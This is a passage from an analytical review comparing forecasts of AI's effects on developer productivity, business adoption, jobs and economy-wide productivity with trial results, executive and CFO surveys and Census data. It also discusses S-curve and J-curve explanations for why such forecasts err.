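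*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at Google that falls between the two designs. Its 96 engineers all worked on the same assigned task, but the task was complex and typical of a large company. They took about 21 percent less time with AI. The table compares these results with METR's. The company intervals are calculated from the standard errors that Cui and colleagues report.

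| Experiment | Participants | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot laboratory trial, 2022 | 95 freelancers | 56% less time | 21% to 89% less |
| Microsoft, 2022–23 | 1,746 developers | 27% more pull requests | 2% to 53% more |
| Accenture, 2023 | 320 developers | 18% more pull requests | 19% fewer to 55% more |
| Electronics manufacturer, 2023 | 3,054 developers | 54% more pull requests | 30% fewer to 138% more |
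| Three companies combined | 4,867 developers | 26% more pull requests | 6% to 46% more |
| Google, 2024 | 96 engineers | 21% less time | Wide |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 developers | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
| METR, late 2025, returning | 10 developers | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, late 2025, new | 47 developers | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that every later study extending the 55 percent result to a broader population found a smaller gain. That result was still the most repeated productivity figure in the literature the review covers. The company trials had no recorded predictions, but anyone who had used the laboratory figure to forecast the gain for a typical software team would have greatly overestimated it.

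Accenture abandoned a second trial after laying off 42 percent of the participants, and Cui and colleagues had to guess who in that trial used Copilot. Including it lowers the combined gain further, to 21 percent, with an interval from about 2 to 41 percent.

### From a faster task to a faster job

Laboratory and company results differ partly because AI affects only some of a person's working time. If AI affects a share *f* of working time and cuts the affected time by a share *s*, the whole job takes a share *f* × *s* less time, and output per hour rises to 1 ÷ (1 − *f* × *s*) times its old level. The table gives the rise in output per hour for the Google result, the Copilot laboratory result and a hypothetical AI that does the affected work instantly.

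| Share of working time affected | AI cuts it by 21% | AI cuts it by 55.8% | AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | 16% | 33% |
| 50% | 12% | 39% | 100% |
| 100% | 27% | 126% | No limit |

If a developer codes for a quarter of the week, even instant coding would raise their output by only a third, because meetings, design work and reviews would take as long as before. For the same reason, AI could write 90 percent of the code without a comparable rise in output.

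The company trials measured pull requests per week, which already reflect the time developers spend on other things, so the 26 percent gain needs no further scaling. It would match the laboratory result if Copilot sped up about 37 percent of a developer's week as much as it sped up writing the small web server. This is plausible, but the intervals are so wide that many other combinations fit too.

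For workers in general, AI affects a much smaller share of the job, so the 26 percent saving on assisted work in the US survey came to about 2 percent of the whole job.

Estimates based on AI usage records tend to lack a comparison with work done without AI. A researcher at METR (2026) estimated time savings from transcripts of seven colleagues' Claude Code sessions, and pointed out that such records leave out everything people do without AI. The result therefore probably overstates the gain for the whole job. Epoch AI adds, in its analysis of coding agents, that engineers without AI would build less, or build something different. Suppose an engineer uses AI to make a chart in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. If she would never have spent more than two hours on it, the chart was worth at most two hours of her time, so AI gained her at most one hour, not nine.

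METR counted the time developers spent revising their code after review, but not the time their colleagues spent reviewing it. Colleagues may have to spend longer on reviews if AI lets developers submit more code.

### Trials outside software

Two papers from 2026 test predictions on much smaller tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 24 tasks that take less than five minutes, such as simple arithmetic or naming an Olympic medalist. One group of participants predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them with or without a chatbot. Predictors expected AI to save about 56 seconds per task on average, cutting the time from 99 seconds to 43. The actual saving was 7.5 seconds, from about 94 to 86, and was not statistically significant.

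People judged their own unaided speed well and misjudged only their speed with AI. On the easier versions of the tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower, because writing the request and reading the answer took longer than doing the task. A better model would not fix this, since the model took only about 3 seconds on average to respond in a companion paper, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). That paper also offers a possible explanation for the misjudgment. Participants found the tasks less effortful with AI even when they were no faster, so people may mistake ease for speed. The two papers come from the same team and use similar tasks, so they do not independently confirm each other.

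People sometimes underestimate AI. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. AI-led interviews resulted in 12 percent more job offers than human-led ones. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business reports that most of the firm's recruiters had predicted the AI would do the same as humans or worse. They may have been reluctant to expect much from a system that did part of their job, whereas the programmers in METR's trial were judging a tool they used in their work.

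### What trials leave out about uptake

In METR's trial and the Copilot laboratory trial, the researchers chose who could use AI and supplied the tool. Outside an experiment, people have to hear about a tool, pay for it or persuade an employer to, and decide it is worth learning. A trial can therefore measure the benefit correctly and still be a poor basis for forecasting how many people will use the tool.

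The company trials come closer because they offered Copilot without requiring anyone to use it. Two weeks after Microsoft's first email, 8.5 percent of invited developers had signed up. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5 percent within two weeks, and by January 2024 it was 75.6 percent. A forecast based on the first two weeks would have been far too low, even though Copilot was free to the developers and worked inside the editor they already used. Cui and colleagues count anyone who tried Copilot once as an adopter, so these rates don't measure how much developers used it.

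Measured benefits are also a poor predictor of whether people keep using AI. After METR's first trial, 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor, although AI had slowed them down on average. Some said working with it took less effort, which may be reason enough to keep using it.

Yu and colleagues recorded a prediction of uptake. Participants who only read the tasks said they would prefer to use AI for 33 percent of them, but participants who did the tasks and were free to choose used it for 47 percent. On the easier tasks the figures were 20 and 38 percent. The two groups were different people, and the first stated a preference, which is not quite a forecast. The gap is still large, and it means people used AI more than predicted even though it saved them less time than predicted.

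In another of the team's experiments, participants who had to do two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5 percent of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7 percent among those who started without it. The group that started with AI was also less likely to agree that the tasks were faster to do alone.

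## Executives' productivity and job forecasts against results

Even a well-run trial covers one task or a few companies, so economists have surveyed executives to learn how AI affects sales and staffing across an economy. They ask executives to estimate AI's past effect on their own firms and to forecast its effect over the next one to three years. In two large surveys from the winter of 2025–26, executives reported small effects so far and forecast much larger ones.

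### Three years back and three years ahead

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Productivity in the table means sales volume per employee.

| | Firms using AI | Productivity, past 3 years | Productivity, next 3 years | Jobs, past 3 years | Jobs, next 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
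| US | 78% | 0.24–0.29% | +2.3% | −0.09% | −1.2% |
| UK | 71% | 0.24–0.29% | +1.9% | −0.14% | −1.4% |
| Germany | 65% | 0.24–0.29% | +0.9% | +0.07% | Smaller effect |
| Australia | 59% | +0.49% | +0.9% | +0.32% | Smaller effect |
| All four | 69% | +0.29% | +1.4% | About zero | −0.7% |

More than 90 percent of the executives said AI had not changed their headcount, and 89 percent said it had not changed productivity. In an earlier abstract, Yotzov and colleagues wrote that more than 80 percent saw no effect on either. The figures are compatible because some firms saw an effect on only one of the two.

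American executives expect AI to raise productivity eight or nine times as much over the next three years as it did over the last three. The forecast job cuts would total about 1.75 million across the four countries by 2028.

The Federal Reserve (2026) compares the executive survey's estimate that 78 percent of American firms use AI with the Census Bureau's estimate of 18 percent a month later. Part of the gap arises because the executive survey weights firms by employment, but the Census rate weighted the same way was still only 32 percent. The executives also chose from a list of technologies that included robotics and image processing, which may capture some use that the general Census question misses.

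The average effects depend on how Yotzov and colleagues converted executives' answers into numbers. Executives could choose a large effect (more than 5 percent in either direction), a small one, or none. The researchers counted a large effect as 7.5 percent and a small one as 2.5 percent. For productivity over the next three years, 60 percent of firms (and so the median firm) forecast no effect, 25 percent a small gain and 12 percent a large one. The firms forecasting a large gain account for about 0.9 points of the 1.4 percent average. That average would be about 2.4 percent if they expect gains of 15 percent, and about 1.2 percent if they expect barely more than 5 percent.

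The British survey had asked the same questions in early 2025. Over about nine months, the expected productivity gain rose from 1.5 to 1.9 percent and the expected job cut from 0.8 to 1.4 percent, although British firms still reported almost no effect so far. The share of British firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 percent in the same period. Across the four countries, executives expect the share to rise by only 6 points in three years, to 75 percent. At the recent British pace, that would take about half a year, so the adoption forecast looks too low.

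About 3,000 American workers answered the same questions as executives in December 2025 and on average expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent over three years. Yotzov and colleagues compare this with the executives' forecast of a 0.7 percent fall, but that figure covers four countries. American executives forecast a 1.2 percent fall, so the gap within the US is about 1.7 points. Workers also expected a smaller productivity gain than executives did, 0.9 percent against 2.3 percent. Executives decide how many people to hire, which gives their forecast more weight, but they may also be repeating what they tell investors. British firms that expected cuts and answered a follow-up question expected about two thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people, which staff may not notice until well after it has begun.

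### Perceived gains and revenue-based gains

At about the same time, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American financial executives, mostly chief financial officers (CFOs), for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. They asked about single years, 2025 and 2026, and obtained two estimates of AI's effect on productivity from the same questionnaire.

One estimate is a perceived productivity gain. Each CFO judged how much AI had changed output per worker. For the other, the researchers took two further answers, on how much AI had changed revenue and how much it had changed the number of employees, and calculated

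Δln(*Y*/*L*) = Δln *Y* − Δln *L*,

where *Y* is revenue, *L* is employment, and Δln is approximately the percentage change. For 2026, large firms expected AI to raise revenue by about 1.8 percent and cut headcount by 0.7 percent, which implies a gain of about 2.5 percent in revenue per worker. In their May revision, Baslandze and colleagues report 2.4 percent for large firms, presumably because some CFOs answered only one of the two questions. More than a quarter of the gain that large firms expect therefore comes from employing fewer people. Small firms expect a similar rise in revenue with almost no change in staff.

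| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gain in output per worker | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Revenue-based gain | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Difference | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |

The revenue-based gain for 2025 ranged from about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services to 0.8 percent in finance. Baslandze and colleagues sometimes call it the "measured" gain, but it depends on CFOs' estimates of AI's effect on revenue, not on company accounts, so overestimates will raise it too.

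The researchers think the perceived gain is larger than the revenue-based gain mainly because revenue arrives late. A company may use AI to build a better product this year and sell it next year, and some quality improvements may never show up in its sales. They point out that the perceived gain for 2025 is about equal to the revenue-based gain expected for 2026 in each of the four sectors they compare. This would fit a one-year delay, but the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same CFOs. It shows only that they expect the revenue to arrive, as most people who had just paid for software would. The perceived gain also grows in 2026, so the difference does not narrow.

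CFOs may overestimate the gain, as the programmers in METR's trial did. Or the gain may be real, but workers keep the time they save. If an accountant finishes a report in three hours instead of four and spends the extra hour catching up on email, her boss may correctly notice faster reports, while revenue and headcount stay the same. Korean workers reported using much of their saved time this way. Competition could also hold down revenue, because a firm that produces more may have to cut its prices if its rivals use AI too.

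The survey's answer bands could also produce part of the difference. CFOs could choose "little to no change" or a rise of 1 to 5 percent, which the researchers counted as 0 and 3 percent. Suppose AI raised output per worker by 1.2 percent and revenue by 0.8 percent, with no change in staff. The perceived gain would be recorded as 3 percent and the revenue-based gain as zero, a difference of 3 points instead of the true 0.4. Baslandze and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the calculation using the lower and upper ends of each band, but this would not remove the problem if "little to no change" still counted as zero.

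Among firms that spent money on AI, those that rated production efficiency a very important reason reported perceived gains 1.1 points higher than others in 2025, but their revenue-based gains were no higher. Firms that wanted to reach or serve customers better reported no extra perceived gain, but their revenue-based gains were 0.8 points higher. Efficiency raises revenue per worker only if the firm sells more or employs fewer people, and in 2025 the firms seeking efficiency had apparently done neither. This is equally consistent with a delay, slack or overestimation.

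The survey planned for late 2026 could distinguish between these explanations. The delay explanation will be much more believable if CFOs report that AI raised revenue per worker by about 1.8 percent during 2026, but hard to defend if they report another 0.6 percent and again forecast a larger gain for the following year.

The two executive surveys also differ on the size of the productivity gains. The CFOs' revenue-based gain for 2025 alone is at least twice what American executives in the four-country survey reported for three years. The CFOs expect a gain of 1.8 percent in one year, while the other executives expect 2.3 percent in three. Baslandze and colleagues write that the other survey generally corroborates theirs, which is true of the direction of the gains but not their size. The job forecasts are closer. The CFOs' answers imply about 502,000 fewer American jobs in 2026, or just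 under 0.4 percent, and three years of losses at that rate would come close to the 1.2 percent in the other survey. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the Atlanta Fed helps run both surveys and one of its economists, Brent Meyer, worked on both papers.

Fifty-nine percent of the CFOs' firms had invested in AI in 2025, and 85 percent expected to in 2026. The CFOs also expected median spending to rise from $2,000 to $35,000.

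### How well executives forecast their own sales

Both teams defend the AI forecasts by showing that their respondents predict ordinary business results well. Yotzov and colleagues compared tens of thousands of firms' forecasts of their own sales and employment with the results a year later. They call the match tight, but the fitted slopes are 0.49 for sales and 0.47 for employment, so if one firm forecast sales growth 10 points higher than another, its actual growth was on average only about 5 points higher.

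The average forecast can be right even when the slope is one half. Suppose one firm forecasts growth of 20 percent and achieves 15 percent, while another forecasts zero and achieves 5 percent. The forecasts are twice as far apart as the results, but both average 10 percent. If AI forecasts follow the same pattern, firms that expect large gains will get less than they forecast, some that expect none will see gains, and the average forecast could still be right.

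Yotzov and colleagues also show that their survey totals rise and fall with national output and employment over about ten years. But they first adjusted the survey series to have the same average and spread as the official series, which removes any constant bias. The comparison is therefore little help in judging whether the forecasts are too high.

In the appendix to the CFO paper, Baslandze and colleagues compare expected and actual growth in sales, prices, wages and costs for 14 industries from 2022 to 2025. The industry averages match closely, though they hide individual firms' errors. The CFOs failed to predict the strong recovery in sales in 2021, after the pandemic. This is a reason for caution, since firms also have little past experience to extrapolate from when a technology is new.

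Executives' forecasts of AI's effect on sales are hard to check because a company's books record sales growth but not how much of it came from AI. A CFO who forecasts 5 percent growth learns a year later whether it happened, but one who forecasts that AI will add 2 percent never sees what sales would have been without AI, so she gets no feedback to improve her forecasts. Executives' good record on sales, and their recent accuracy about whether they would use AI at all, are therefore only weak evidence that their forecasts of AI's effects are accurate. The surveys also tested forecasts one year ahead, while the four-country forecast of AI's effects covers three years.

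### Tasks and jobs since early 2024

Some earlier expectations covered periods that have now ended. In *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues used a supplement to the Census Bureau's business survey from December 2023 to February 2024. Firms using AI reported whether it had performed tasks that workers used to do, whether it had changed their headcount, and what they expected in the next six months.

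The Bureau did not ask these questions again six months later. The next comparable figures come from the winter 2025–26 supplement, which *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* describes. The table therefore compares a six-month forecast with results from about a year and a half after the forecast period ended.

| Share of AI-using firms | Winter 2023–24 | Expected within six months | Winter 2025–26 |
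|---|---|---|---|
| AI does tasks workers used to do | 26.6% | 34.4% | At most 34% |
| Of those, more than a small number of tasks | 15.4% | 20.8% | Up to 29% |
| AI reduced headcount | 2.6% | 6.1% | 2% |

The upper limit of 34 percent comes from the finding that 66 percent of AI-using firms used AI only to help workers with their tasks. The remaining third includes firms where AI created new tasks without replacing old ones, so the share that replaced tasks is probably lower. *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* (Jarmin, 2026), a presentation by a Census Bureau official, gives about one in four, although that may be the older figure. The share of AI-using firms that replace tasks has therefore risen by less than they expected, and may not have risen at all.

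Firms that use AI to replace tasks are replacing more of them than firms had expected. A companion poster to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, based on the same data, reports that the share of these firms replacing only a small number of tasks fell from 85 percent to 71 percent in two years. Firms had forecast a fall to 79 percent.

The forecast of job cuts was about three times too high, assuming the 2 percent is a share of AI-using firms, as it was in the earlier survey. If it is a share of all firms, it equals about 11 percent of AI users, and the forecast was too low. The first reading is more likely because the supplement two years earlier put the figure at 2.6 percent of AI-using firms. Firms in early 2024 also expected staff increases to become more common, from 2.8 to 6.5 percent of users, so they were forecasting more change in both directions, not a net loss of jobs.

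The definition of an AI user could explain part of the small change in these shares. The wider Census question of November 2025 added firms that may use AI only to write advertisements. Such firms have less reason to replace tasks or cut staff, so they lower the percentages.

Task replacement across all firms grew much more than expected. In early 2024, about 7 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months, and about a third of those, or roughly 2.3 percent of all firms, expected it to take over tasks. Two years later, 18 percent of firms used AI. If one in four of them replaced tasks, the share was 4.5 percent of all firms, about twice the forecast. Much of the difference is due to the wider survey question.

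### What early adopters wanted from AI

Highfill and Samuels at the Bureau of Economic Analysis tested a vaguer kind of expectation, firms' reasons for adopting AI. They took the reasons from a 2019 Census survey covering adoption between 2016 and 2018, and compared them with later changes in output, inputs and productivity in the same industries. The most common reasons were to improve the quality or reliability of a process, upgrade outdated processes, automate tasks and expand the range of products.

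According to TechInformed, the motive most clearly linked to productivity growth was expanding the range of goods or services. Industries where this motive was relatively strong later had faster growth in both labor productivity and *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to all inputs combined, including equipment and purchased services. The CFO Survey found much the same pattern among individual firms, where new products and better customer service were associated with higher revenue per worker.

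Industries that wanted to automate labor did not show a statistically significant fall in labor's contribution to growth. They used more capital and bought fewer services from other companies, which could mean that AI replaced outside contractors before it replaced staff. Highfill and Samuels also found that AI use was associated with more intensive research and development.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis concludes that firms sometimes got what they wanted from AI, but that often no clear link appeared between their motives and the results. The test could hardly have found much, since only 3.4 percent of firms used AI in 2018. Yotzov and colleagues cite estimates that these firms employed about 13 percent of workers. If AI had raised their productivity by 10 percent, a very large gain, productivity in the average industry would have risen by about 1.3 percent over several years, which would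 be hard to separate from the effects of other events, including a pandemic. The motives also didn't specify an amount or a date, so a firm that wanted to automate one task and did so would consider that a success, even though the industry data would show no effect.

### Productivity in the whole economy

Economists' forecasts for the whole economy differ by a factor of more than twenty. Baslandze and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's 2025 estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) used a similar framework and got between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points *a year*, or 0.8 to 1.3 points a year when they reasoned from earlier technological revolutions. Yotzov and colleagues cite forecasts by Misch and colleagues (2025) at the International Monetary Fund for Europe, and by Briggs and Kodnani (2023) at Goldman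 Sachs for US labor productivity, which is output per worker or hour.

| Forecast | Published figure | Equivalent over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, US | At most 0.66% over ten years | At most 0.66% |
| Misch and colleagues, Europe | About 1.1% over five years | About 2.2% |
| Aghion and Bunel, by tasks | 0.07–1.24 points a year | 0.7–13% |
| Aghion and Bunel, from past revolutions | 0.8–1.3 points a year | 8–14% |
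| Briggs and Kodnani, US labor productivity | 1.5 points a year | 16% |

Acemoglu's ceiling is almost the same as the bottom of Aghion and Bunel's range. Both calculations start from tasks. Under Hulten's theorem, the economy's productivity gain is roughly the share of its costs that AI affects multiplied by the saving on those costs. As an invented example, if AI affects 7 percent of costs and saves 10 percent on them, productivity rises by 0.7 percent, but if it affects 30 percent and saves 40 percent, productivity rises by 12 percent. Forecasters who agree on the theory can therefore make very different forecasts, because nobody knows how many tasks companies will hand to AI by the 2030s or how much they will save.

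The CFOs' answers fit poorly with Acemoglu's low estimate. Baslandze and colleagues attribute only about 15 percent of the revenue-based gain to extra capital per worker, since most firms rent AI by subscription. The remaining gain is 0.5 percent for 2025 and an expected 1.5 percent for 2026. If these figures represented total factor productivity growth for the whole economy, the two years together would be three times Acemoglu's upper limit for ten years.

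Adding up CFOs' answers overstates the economy's gain from AI, even if every CFO answers accurately, because their figure includes higher prices and sales won from competitors. If AI helps one hotel take 2 percent of another's guests, the first hotel's CFO will correctly report a gain, but the two hotels together have sold no more rooms. The second hotel's CFO is unlikely to attribute the loss to AI that a competitor used.

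US productivity grew faster in 2024 and 2025. Baslandze and colleagues note that some economists give AI part of the credit, but that its role is unclear. Executives at American firms in the four-country survey reported a small contribution from AI, less than 0.3 percent over three years, or under 0.1 points a year. The CFOs' estimate of 0.6 percent for 2025 would be a more noticeable share. Data center construction also added to economic growth in 2025, but that is spending on producing AI and would have raised output even if nobody had used the AI.

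The estimates from the industry accounts are larger but hard to believe. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, compared the industries that used AI most in 2022 with the others, before and after 2021. Total factor productivity in the AI-heavy group grew about 2 percentage points a year faster than its earlier trend, and labor productivity about 1.3 points faster. When they chose the AI-heavy industries by 2018 use instead, the productivity effect fell to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

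If a tenth of an industry's firms used AI and all its firms were the same size, the users would have had to improve by 20 points a year to produce a 2-point effect. More likely, the AI-heavy industries, such as information and professional services, differed from the rest in other ways as the economy recovered from the pandemic. The data end in 2023, about a year after the launch of ChatGPT, and cover only two years of the supposed effect. Highfill and Samuels call the results preliminary.

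In April 2026, Jarmin described the evidence of AI's effect on productivity as "sparse and niche". He also cited research on American manufacturers in which productivity followed a J-curve, falling after firms adopted AI and recovering later. If that pattern is common, early data will understate the eventual gain. The precedent of computers suggests a long wait for clear evidence. Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and according to Highfill and Samuels, economists took about 13 years to agree on how much computers had contributed.

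### Jobs outside the executive surveys

A Danish study gives some support to executives' reports that AI has hardly changed their headcount. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), whose study Yotzov and colleagues summarize, estimated that as of 2024 chatbots had near-zero effects on earnings and employment, for both individual workers and whole workplaces. The result counts against any forecast of large job losses within two years of ChatGPT's release. It can't settle forecasts for 2026 or 2028, because coding agents came into wide use only after 2024.

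An average near zero can hide large effects on small groups. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study of American payroll records by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who estimated that generative AI had reduced employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations by 16 percent relative to other workers. If this group made up 1 percent of all employees (an invented figure), losing 16 percent of it would reduce total employment by 0.16 percent, close to what British executives reported for the past three years and somewhat more than American executives reported. A loss among young workers would also fit the British firms' plan to reduce staff mainly by hiring less, which affects people looking for their first job.

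In the industry accounts, by contrast, employment of workers under 25 in AI-heavy industries rose after 2021 relative to that of workers aged 25 to 44, although the younger workers' relative pay fell. Those data stop in 2023, cover whole industries and come from the same preliminary paper, so the payroll records are better evidence.

Surveys of employers miss freelancers. Teutloff and colleagues (2025), also cited in *Firm Data on AI*, found that after ChatGPT's release demand for freelance writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24 percent. If a company stopped buying freelance translations, its executive would truthfully report no effect on its own jobs.

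### When the remaining forecasts fall due

| Forecast | Due | What can be judged in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Census firms, task replacement and headcount | Mid-2024 | Breadth of task replacement and job cuts too high, depth too low, on a later and wider survey |
| CFOs, gains, spending and jobs for 2026 | End of 2026 | Nothing until CFOs report on the year |
| Executives in four countries | Winter 2028–29 | Only the adoption forecast, which looks low |
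| Misch and colleagues | About 2030 | Nothing |
| Acemoglu; Aghion and Bunel; Briggs and Kodnani | Early to mid-2030s | The highest figures look early if AI's contribution is still under 0.1 points a year |

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the median economist, AI company employee, policy researcher, expert forecaster and member of the public all expected the US economy to be growing by 2.5 percent a year by 2030. Baseline forecasts from government agencies and private forecasters are typically 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. The experts expected growth of around 4 percent if AI systems surpassed people at many kinds of work by then. Growth of 4 percent would be easy to notice, but growth of 2.5 percent would be hard to attribute to AI, because a half-point difference is within normal year-to-year variation.

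The same difficulty applies to a forecast of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. No official series is precise enough to confirm it. Evidence can count against the forecast only if gains are far larger than predicted and economists can trace them to AI.

Yotzov and colleagues planned to repeat their survey twice a year from 2026, which will let them compare executives' forecasts with what the same executives later say happened. Both will be opinions about AI's effect. A stricter test would compare each firm's forecast with its actual sales per employee, and with sales per employee at similar firms that made little use of AI. The British team already links its survey to company accounts.

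## Why the errors run in both directions

Forecasters underestimated AI revenue. They overestimated how many people would use agents, how much time AI would save experienced programmers and how many firms would cut jobs. Businesses' forecasts of whether they would use AI at all were close. Neither general optimism nor general pessimism can produce this pattern. The table lists six possible explanations and the errors each would cause by itself.

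| Explanation | Forecasts turn out | Size of error | Timing of uptake or gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake follows an S-curve with an unknown ceiling | Too high or too low, and more often too low if fitted to early data | Small at first, then grows for years | Early or late |
| Firms have to reorganize before they gain | Too high on productivity at first, too low later | Largest where most has to change | Years late |
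| Forecasters want to sell, raise money or motivate staff | Too high in public, too low where missing is costly | Largest where nobody can check | Late |
| A few heavy users do most of the spending | Too low on revenue, too high on typical use | Large on both | Revenue early, wide use late |
| Vendors run short of chips | Too high on sales | Limited by the shortage | Late, then a catch-up |
| Customers switch between vendors | Too high for one vendor, too low for another | Small for the whole market | Changes from month to month |

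### S-curves and unknown ceilings

Economists usually describe diffusion with an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The most common version is the logistic curve:

*y*(*t*) = *L* ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *y* is uptake at time *t*, *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the growth rate at the start, and *t*₀ is the midpoint, when uptake reaches half the ceiling and rises fastest. If *k* is 0.76, uptake at first grows about 2.1-fold a year. The growth rate then falls as fewer non-users remain, and at any moment it is *r* = *k*(1 − *y*/*L*).

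Suppose the share of firms using AI rises from 2 to 8 percent in two years. Three forecasters assume it will level off at 20, 50 and 90 percent respectively, and each chooses the growth rate that fits the 2 and 8 percent figures.

| | Ceiling 20%, *k* = 0.90 | Ceiling 50%, *k* = 0.76 | Ceiling 90%, *k* = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Year 1 | 4.3% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Year 2 (now) | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
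| Year 4 | 16.0% | 23.3% | 26.6% |
| Year 6 | 19.2% | 40.0% | 57.8% |

In year 1 the curves are less than 0.3 points apart, and the Census Bureau's biweekly figure moves by more than that through chance alone. If the true ceiling is 50 percent, the lowest forecast is 7 points too low in year 4 and 21 points too low in year 6, while the highest is 3 and then 18 points too high. In that case, use reaches 30 percent after 4.7 years, half a year later than in the highest forecast, while the lowest forecast never reaches 30 percent. A forecaster who knows the ceiling but sets *k* 0.1 too high or too low is also off by about 5 points in year 4.

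In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain that early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate and almost none about the ceiling, and that this reverses after the midpoint. Rearranging the growth equation gives the ceiling as *L* = *k* × *y* ÷ (*k* − *r*). The estimate therefore depends on how far growth has already slowed, *k* − *r*, which is a small difference between two noisy numbers. With *k* at 0.76 and use at 8 percent, a measured growth rate of 0.64 implies a ceiling of 51 percent, and one of 0.69 implies 87 percent. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?* (2019) uses a similar formula, which in one case gave a ceiling barely above the capacity already installed and half the minimum target.

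Fitted curves tend to underestimate uptake. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, warns that a fitted S-curve levels off as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates of the ceiling drift toward twice the current level, and they suggest treating them as a lower bound. They also note that the first users may differ from everyone else, in which case early data contain no information about the rest.

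Business adoption of AI has already leveled off once and then risen again. Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for businesses, publishes the share of its customers that pay for AI. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) put that share at 45 percent in November 2025, unchanged from the month before. Ramp's economist declined to call this the end of the boom, and by October 2026 the share was 56.8 percent, although Ramp had changed its method in between. A curve fitted to the flat months would have leveled off more than 10 points too low.

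The ceiling matters less when forecasters know it. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) sets it at the total number of passenger cars. The share of firms using AI can't exceed 100 percent, but revenue has no such limit, and forecasters have to guess how fast it will multiply. A forecaster who expects revenue to triple each year when it grows fivefold each year will be 40 percent too low after one year and 64 percent too low after two. This is consistent with past forecasts, which were off by a factor of almost two for revenue and by about 2 percentage points for business adoption.

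Diffusion curves are less useful for explaining the direction of the errors. They fit the pattern of businesses overestimating their AI use in early 2024 and underestimating it in 2026, but they would also have fit the reverse. Their clearest prediction is that errors grow with the length of the forecast, which is largely untested because most of the forecasts graded so far covered a year or less.

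### Reorganizing before gaining

The Solow paradox, named after Robert Solow for his remark about computers and the productivity statistics, describes companies spending heavily on a technology for years before economists can find its effect. In 2021, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed an explanation called the *productivity J-curve*. A general-purpose technology brings gains only after firms redesign their work, retrain people and change how they make decisions. This *complementary investment* takes working time, but the statistics do not include a redesigned process as output.

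A hypothetical firm has 100 people and $10 million in sales. In the first year, six of them spend all their time redesigning how the firm works, and AI makes the other 94 people 2 percent more productive. Sales fall to about $9.6 million, and measured productivity falls with them. In the second year, all 100 people return to their normal work, and the new process raises their output to 10 percent above the original level. Sales reach $11 million, so measured productivity rises almost 15 percent in a year. The figures understate the firm's progress in the first year, when it was developing the new process, and overstate it in the second.

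If this is the main cause, forecasts of large productivity gains will be too high for some years, and forecasts extrapolated from the early disappointments will then be too low. The errors should be largest where the most work needs redesigning. The research review *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials, 15 to 30 percent in field experiments and generally less in natural experiments, where researchers study changes they did not arrange. It also reports that traditional companies often changed how they work only a little, even when individuals became more productive.

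That pattern fits the first half of the J, but it has other possible causes. More than 70 percent of the experiments in the review used simple, well-defined tasks, which may suit AI better than ordinary work does. The difference between perceived and revenue-based gains in the CFO survey could be a delay of this kind, overestimation or slack. Only the later rise would settle the question, and the theory gives no date for it, so a forecaster could blame the J-curve for disappointing results for years without being proved wrong.

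A better test is whether firms that had already made such investments take up AI faster. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, tested this with remote work. He proposes that adopting one technology gives a firm skills and systems that make the next one easier to adopt. He measures AI adoption by the share of a firm's US job postings that mention generative AI.

Firms that like new technology may adopt both remote work and AI, so Schubert compared firms that faced different amounts of pressure to offer remote work. Firms faced more pressure if they hired in places where many competing employers could offer it. The firms he compared were otherwise similar, including in how well their own jobs suited remote work. A rise of 10 percentage points in remote hiring in 2021–22 increased the share of postings mentioning generative AI in 2023–24 by 0.4 points. The effect was 0.7 points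 when he compared occupations within the same firm.

These effects are very large compared with the average, since only about 0.1 percent of the average firm's postings mentioned generative AI. The estimates are also much larger than those from a simple comparison of firms, so their direction is more believable than their size. Job postings reflect official policy and miss employees who use a chatbot on their own initiative.

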